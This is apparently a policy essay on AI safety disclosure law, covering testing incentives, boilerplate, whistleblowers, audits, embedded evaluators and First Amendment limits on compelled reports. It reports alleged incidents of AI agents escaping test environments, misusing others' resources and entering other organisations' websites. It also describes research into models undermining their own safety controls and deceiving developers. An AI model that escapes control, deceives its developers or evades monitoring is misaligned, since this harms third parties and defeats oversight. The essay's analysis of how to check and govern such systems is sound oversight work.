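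The last row shows the main weakness of compulsory testing. Suppose 20 models in 100 are flawed and the original test catches them all. The easier test fails only 5, so it misses three quarters of the flawed models, and the company gains 9 by choosing it. A law that requires companies to test therefore needs to let someone else choose the test, or at least judge it.

That person would also need enough access to do the job. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define that term.

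The American state laws are closest to the second row. They make a large developer publish the results of its risk assessments, but they don't list the tests it must run. This clearly doesn't discourage all testing, since the leading companies still test a great deal and sometimes publish embarrassing results. Their customers ask about safety, and many of their staff care about it.

Polinsky and Shavell also found that the choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter if a company must pay for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless, because it then gains nothing by hiding a risk. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability can't replace a testing rule for the worst risks.

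Monitoring raises the same problem as testing. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely, and it told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

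The state put the figure in its lawsuit, and another company might conclude that not counting is safer. But the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to look properly before the attack. If a court agrees, not looking will become expensive too, as in the third row of the table.

### Safety theatre and boilerplate

A company can also run many tests that reveal little. Safety theatre is activity that makes a company look careful without lowering the risk. Outsiders can easily see how long a system card is or who the company's partners are, but they can't easily see whether a test was hard. A company that wants credit for safety therefore does best to put its effort into what outsiders can see. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who uses "transparency-washing" for a related practice in which disclosure serves large technology companies by giving an illusion of real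 change.

A company could commission a rigorous test of a finished model, report it accurately and still reassure people about the wrong thing. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside the companies, but the timing of the incident supports it.

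Companies should disclose evidence that a careless company would find hard to produce. For monitoring, that could be the share of planted attacks that the monitors caught. For testing, it could be the number of serious problems found in the past year and what the company changed as a result. If a large testing programme found no serious problems, either the models were remarkably good or the tests were too easy, and an outside evaluator should find out which.

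Boilerplate is standard wording that would be true of almost any company. Every specific statement gives an opponent something to disprove, so lawyers prefer general ones and reuse wording that has caused no trouble. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the annual reports American companies filed with the SEC from 1996 to 2013 became longer, more repetitive and less specific, and carried over more of the previous year's text. New disclosure requirements explained most of the extra length. The thin documents that companies posted about their training data under California's law suggest that AI disclosure could become boilerplate too.

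A form with set fields makes boilerplate harder to write. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of OpenAI's proposed federal framework written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) says that a reporting duty should specify the fields a company must fill in, how detailed the answers must be, and how often it must update them. A company can answer "describe your approach to monitoring" with pleasant generalities, but "percentage of internal agent activity that your monitors cover" requires a number, which someone still has to check.

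### Four ways to check a claim

| Check | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false statements | A specific claim that documents or witnesses disprove | Vague claims, reasonable mistakes, tests that nobody ran |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden results, broken internal rules, pressure to skip a test | Problems that no employee has noticed or dares to report |
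| Independent audits | A company that doesn't do what its framework promises | A weak framework, or a risk outside the audit's scope |
| Evaluators inside the company | Problems in training and internal use, and gaps between practice and paperwork | Whatever the company doesn't let them see, or a model that fools everyone |

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large ones from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. It excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That exception is sensible, since engineers are often wrong about what a model can do. But it means the state must prove what the company knew or should have known, which usually takes internal emails or a witness.

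Employees can reveal whether a company looks for bad news and tells the truth about it. California's SB 53 stops companies from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. An engineer in another role who reports a legal practice they think is dangerous therefore has less protection.

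SB 53 also limits whom those employees may tell. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators.

This gap may already matter. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, which could make an evaluator's work harder whatever the reason for the dismissals. Lawmakers could help by adding approved evaluators to the list of people staff may tell.

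In September 2026 the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people who work for AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* warns that concerns staff raise internally may now reach the state, whether or not they are well founded. Some reports will be mistaken, but officials can check them against a company's records. Without the reports, officials would have to guess which records to request.

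### Who will do the audits

Illinois will require audits from 2028, and these will need qualified auditors. California's legislature passed two bills in 2026 that would help build an auditing profession. According to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations capable of assessing AI risks, and AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and would set rules on their independence, transparency and accountability. Neither bill, as described there, would require AI companies to hire an auditor. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported at the start of October that Governor Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards. These may be the same two bills, but the article did not name them.

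Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, announced the company's support for both bills. He said OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it was now backing, and had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI's abilities. OpenAI would still prefer the federal government to require assessments and set the standards for assessors.

Khan sees two gaps in the audits that OpenAI proposes. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework doesn't judge whether its public report is complete or whether the redactions are fair. Illinois's audits have at least the first gap. Khan proposes that companies file a confidential, unredacted version of the report with a regulator, and that someone be appointed to settle disputes over redactions.

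Khan also questions whether private auditors are the best choice. There are only about five frontier companies, so a government team could assess all of them, and it might be faster and more independent than an industry built from scratch. New York is trying something in between. Its new Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, will test advanced AI systems and help the state's AI office review the safety frameworks that companies submit. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts its backing at $55 million in donations and capital. Such a centre doesn't depend on the companies for business, but it needs either their cooperation or a law that gives it access.

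### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR, published an open letter on what such an arrangement would need. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

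The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
- They can speak freely to the board and the company's other governing bodies.
- They can publish their results, and the company can't retaliate against them.
- Each company takes in several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

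The letter also says that an evaluator should not do other significant business with the company. After the Enron scandal, Congress stopped accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, for much the same reason. A firm that earns far more from a client's other contracts than from the audit has a lot to lose by writing a harsh report. The people who wrote the letter would benefit from the jobs they describe, but the conditions would apply to them too.

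Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, would have trouble meeting that last condition. Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is very large, so whether it depends on Anthropic is debatable, but the letter's wording would rule out the joint business even if it is a small part of Accenture's work.

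METR comes much closer to what the letter asks for. Anthropic gave the six METR researchers work laptops and office space, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR may also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed from a report and whether it thinks the removal was justified. But METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators on the middle level see less than METR but can publish without approval. Those on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

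OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The two sides have agreed limits on the team's access, but Apollo may explain those limits in public.

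Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting the White House accord, whose terms were less demanding than that promise. Mowshowitz's criticism will matter little if the pilot leads to wider access in the spring, but otherwise OpenAI will have kept only a weaker promise than the one Altman made.

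Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But unlike bank inspectors, METR and Apollo can be sent away by the company and can't order it to change. Inspectors who have that power can still fail to get problems fixed. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but hadn't pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them.

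Evaluators inside a company can find things that no outside test or annual audit would. They can read training records while a model is changing, and ask an engineer why a monitor was off last Tuesday. Their main weakness is that they may come to like their hosts or want to be invited back. Having several evaluators in each company would help, as would a fixed term that the company can't shorten.

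### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public complaint under the law. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The dispute is over whether the model was autonomous enough to trigger those safeguards. The group says OpenAI can't show that it wasn't, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It adds that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

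The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. By December it did not seem to have announced any case under SB 53, although it could be investigating privately. The framework's ambiguity makes it hard to enforce, because to win a case the state would have to persuade a judge to adopt its reading of a document that OpenAI wrote and can revise.

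California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has done more with older laws. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that his office is also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complies with state law. The lawsuit followed on 16 November.

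Much of the complaint is about truthfulness. The state alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing to experiment despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state also says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on these allegations.

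Under the unfair competition law, the state is asking for 2,500 dollars from each defendant for each violation, compared with up to one million under SB 53. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Each defendant would owe 25,000 dollars for ten misleading statements if each statement counted once, but far more if every customer who saw a statement counted separately.

Other states are also using general laws. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few have sued or are considering suing over AI agents that got into other organisations' websites, mostly under consumer protection law. These laws punish a company for misleading people or causing harm, but they don't require it to publish anything in advance.

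New York will be the next test. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which James announced on 17 November, will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act from January. It will also propose policies and lend technical expertise to the office's other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). In late November it was still hiring lawyers, so companies' first filings may arrive before it has enough staff to read them.

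### Whether it is too early to audit

Cotra thinks the recent talk of auditing and verifying is premature. An auditor can check a statement like "the board approved this release on 3 May", but not one like "the risk of losing control of this model is low", because there is no agreed way to measure that risk. She thinks auditing will eventually be a valuable role for outsiders, but for now she wants them to work more like scientists, choosing an important question, forming a hypothesis and finding inventive ways to test it.

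Khan similarly worries that Congress could override the state laws in a day and leave nothing that works in their place. The evaluations, comparable reports and audits in OpenAI's blueprint all depend on methods that don't yet exist, and Khan expects those methods to take years to develop.

An early audit could also do harm. If an auditor certifies that a company has complied with a vague framework, the public may wrongly think that someone has checked the model's safety.

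Cotra is probably right that nobody can yet certify a frontier model as safe. But many of the important claims are about what a company did, and an auditor could check those today. An auditor could find out whether the company ran its tests before its staff started using the model, whether its monitors covered every internal agent, and whether an engineer's warning reached anyone who could act on it. California's allegations against OpenAI are largely of this kind.

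Auditing could also make vague promises more precise. If an auditor had to list every promise too unclear to judge, the company would have a reason to rewrite those promises before the next audit. Illinois could ask its auditors for such a list in 2028, even if they could not judge half of the framework.

Evaluators inside a company can do the scientific work that Cotra wants without waiting for the company to make better claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining their controls, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. None of these questions depends on what OpenAI has said about its own safety.

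## Legal limits on forcing companies to speak

An American company can ask a court to strike down a law that requires it to publish bad news. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies' right to stay silent as well as their right to speak. Even a law that requires only commercial facts must therefore pass a constitutional test, and the outcome often depends on which test the court applies.

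| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*Zauderer*, 1985) | Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial information | The duty reasonably serves a substantial interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
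| Strict | Non-commercial speech whose content the state dictates | The duty serves a compelling interest, and no less restrictive rule would do |

The lenient test comes from a dispute over a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer told readers in Ohio that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to make him add that fact.

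In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California law requiring licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and that abortion is a controversial subject. It added that it was not questioning established health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

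Most AI disclosure cases will probably start in California, where appeals go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Its rulings don't bind judges in New York or Illinois, though those judges may find them persuasive.

### Two California laws that asked for opinions

A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category, what they did about them and how often users appealed. X Corp., which owns the platform X, challenged the law in court.

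A trial judge applied the lenient test and sided with the state, since the law only made companies describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed him. Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, wrote that a company's definition of hate speech or disinformation reveals its opinion on a fiercely contested question. Anything it reported would anger some of its users. The court applied the strict test, and the state did not argue that the law could pass it.

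California had called the law a transparency measure that would help people choose a platform. Smith replied that customers might also want to know the political affiliations of a company's managers, but that a law forcing companies to reveal them still wouldn't be a rule about commerce. The court did not decide whether the state could still require companies to report neutral facts, such as the text of their terms or when a human reviews an automated decision.

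Less than three weeks earlier, the same three judges had ruled on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. The code required online businesses to write a report on each service that children were likely to use, assessing whether its design could expose children to harmful or "potentially harmful" content, among other risks. Businesses then had to make a plan, with a timetable, to reduce those risks, and give the report to the attorney general on request.

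In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, too, the state had asked for opinions. Judge Smith (2024) explained that a company can't estimate the risk that a child researching eating disorders will see harmful material without first deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful. The duty to reduce the risk also made companies censor on the state's behalf. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the speech.

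The court left a good deal of room for other laws, though. It contrasted the code with a California privacy rule requiring companies to count the requests they receive to delete personal data, and said a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks "might not create a problem". It also lifted the trial court's block on several other parts of the code. In March 2025, the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, blocked the code again in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* reports that the appeals court later let parts of the code take effect and objected to other parts only because their wording was too vague.

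### The climate ruling of November 2026

The closest parallel to AI risk reports is now a case about reporting greenhouse gas emissions. On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws (National Law Review, *Split Decision*, 2026). California can make companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about the company that matter to investors. It probably can't make them report the emissions of their suppliers and customers.

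The panel also held that the state probably can't require companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change. Such a report forces a company to make subjective, forward-looking judgements on a politically contested issue, so the judges treated it as non-commercial speech. They thought the state could encourage voluntary reports instead. The ruling is preliminary, and the losing side on each point could still seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court.

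### xAI's challenge to the training data law

Elon Musk's company xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's law requiring summaries of training data. A court brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports the state, cites an xAI safety framework dated one day after xAI sued. So xAI was fighting one disclosure law while publishing the kind of document that another, SB 53, was about to require.

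According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continues. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. His order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A customer might want to know whether a company trained its model on medical data. xAI claimed that the state wanted to influence its model's views by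 exposing "biased" data, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. The phrase xAI relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial. But he noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient test outside misleading advertising, so he chose the intermediate one. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim but had not shown that it was likely to. Evidence might later show that a high-level summary hardly helps consumers, or that the law requires more than it needs to. The thin documents that companies have posted under the law could therefore help xAI, because it is hard to justify requiring disclosures that inform nobody.

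On vagueness, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint while objecting that the law didn't define it.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California wants the Ninth Circuit to use the lenient test. Its supporters include a free-speech organisation. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues for giving governments substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

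The court heard the appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. The judges do not seem to have ruled by early December.

The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis to sue. But a ruling on training data would settle little about safety documents, because the two kinds of disclosure require companies to say quite different things.

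### Which AI disclosures are most exposed

The table applies these decisions to five kinds of AI disclosure, ordered from least to most vulnerable to legal challenge. The ranking is an interpretation, since no court seems to have ruled on the speech questions that SB 53 raises, and judges outside the Ninth Circuit could reason differently.

| Disclosure | Closest comparison | Exposure to a speech challenge |
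|---|---|---|
| Test score | A company's own emissions | Low |
| Incident report | A company's own emissions | Low for the events, higher for judgements about them |
| Confidential filing | The children's code reports | Depends on the contents |
| Safety framework | X's terms of service, but perhaps also its definitions | Moderate |
| The company's own estimate of catastrophic risk | The climate risk report | High |

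A test score is a fact about the company's own product. A company can report that "the model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks" without giving an opinion on whether AI is dangerous. The state would have a weaker case if it made the company add that the model was therefore a threat to the public. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a compelled cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientific bodies disagreed about whether it causes cancer.

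Incident reports are also mainly factual, covering events such as an agent entering another company's network. But SB 53 covers a model's deception of its developer only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which requires a judgement. A trigger based on what the model did would be easier to defend in court. Many incidents involve models that customers can't buy, so the state could not justify requiring reports on them as a way to help people choose a product. It would have to justify them as serving investors or public safety.

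Confidential filing reduces the burden on a company, but *NetChoice* shows that it still raises a constitutional question. The court also noted that secrecy can weaken the state's case, because the public learns little from a report it never sees. That problem would affect a consumer law more than SB 53, whose filings are meant to help officials respond to danger. But the summaries that companies send to California's emergency office contain their assessments of catastrophic risk, so requiring them may be nearly as open to constitutional challenge as requiring a published estimate.

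A safety framework is harder to classify. Much of it describes the company's existing procedures, and X did not appeal against the duty to post its terms of service. However, SB 53 also requires a developer to explain how it defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, which resembles requiring X to explain how it defines extremism. The framework should be easier to defend, because the developer has to explain when its own product would become too dangerous, whereas X had to give a view on other people's political speech. But a company that thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated could argue that the whole subject is political.

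The company's own estimate of catastrophic risk is the disclosure most open to legal challenge, because it is subjective, about the future and on a contested subject. California could reply that an AI risk report is closer to a safety warning than a climate risk report is, because it covers harm the company's product might cause rather than harm the company might suffer. The state could also note that the company chooses its own words and may write that the risk is negligible. If a judge suggested voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative, California could point to Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Zhu's finding that companies often weaken their commitments without telling readers.

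A legislature can reduce this legal risk by asking companies for evidence instead of judgments, which Cotra and Greenblatt recommend for reasons unrelated to the Constitution. The open default that radical transparency requires would be harder to defend under the two stricter tests than a list of required disclosures, because the state would have to show that a duty to publish almost everything goes no further than necessary.

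### Trade secrets and takings

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property, in a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to regulators. The result depended largely on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Monsanto could have a claim if the government had promised secrecy and then published the data, but not if the company had known when submitting them that the government might disclose them. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public.

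AB 2013 is open to this takings argument because it has no general exception for trade secrets. But Bernal found that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". To win on this point, a company may have to show a judge, probably under seal, what it would lose. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, which makes a takings claim against it much weaker. A rule requiring total research transparency would face the strongest takings claim.

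### Federal override of state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, but a president can't do so by executive order alone, so the order of December 2025 relies on federal agencies. It set up the Justice Department's litigation task force and told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, including any that compel disclosure in ways that violate the First Amendment. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. An agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that Congress has given the commission power over AI models.

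The federal government could argue that state AI laws burden trade between the states. Business groups made this argument against the climate laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all of the pork sold there came from other states. No court is known to have blocked SB 53 on any of these grounds.

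A federal statute would be a much more serious threat to the state laws. Its effect would depend on whether it set a ceiling, which states could not exceed, or a floor, which they could build on. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have set a ceiling, while Trahan's November outline would set a floor. Neither has passed. A floor may have better prospects in the new Congress than in this one, but the president could veto it.

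A federal disclosure law would have to pass the same First Amendment tests as a state law. Companies that prefer one national rule to fifty state rules could still challenge any parts that require them to state opinions.

### The European Union

European judges ask whether a compelled disclosure is proportionate, instead of using these three tests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, property and the freedom to run a business, but it allows proportionate limits, meaning ones that serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice used this approach to uphold health warnings covering 65 per cent of the front and back of cigarette packets. In November 2025 a lower EU court rejected Amazon's challenge to its status under the Digital Services Act, which requires it to keep a public archive of its advertisements, among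 other duties.

An AI company in Europe would therefore challenge a disclosure demand on grounds of necessity and confidentiality. The AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive, and the training data summary it requires must give due weight to those secrets. A company could claim that a particular demand exposes more than the regulator needs. But it would gain little by objecting that it was being made to state an opinion. Under the Code of Practice, companies have to give the AI Office their own estimate of a model's systemic risk, which is the disclosure an American court would be most likely to strike down.
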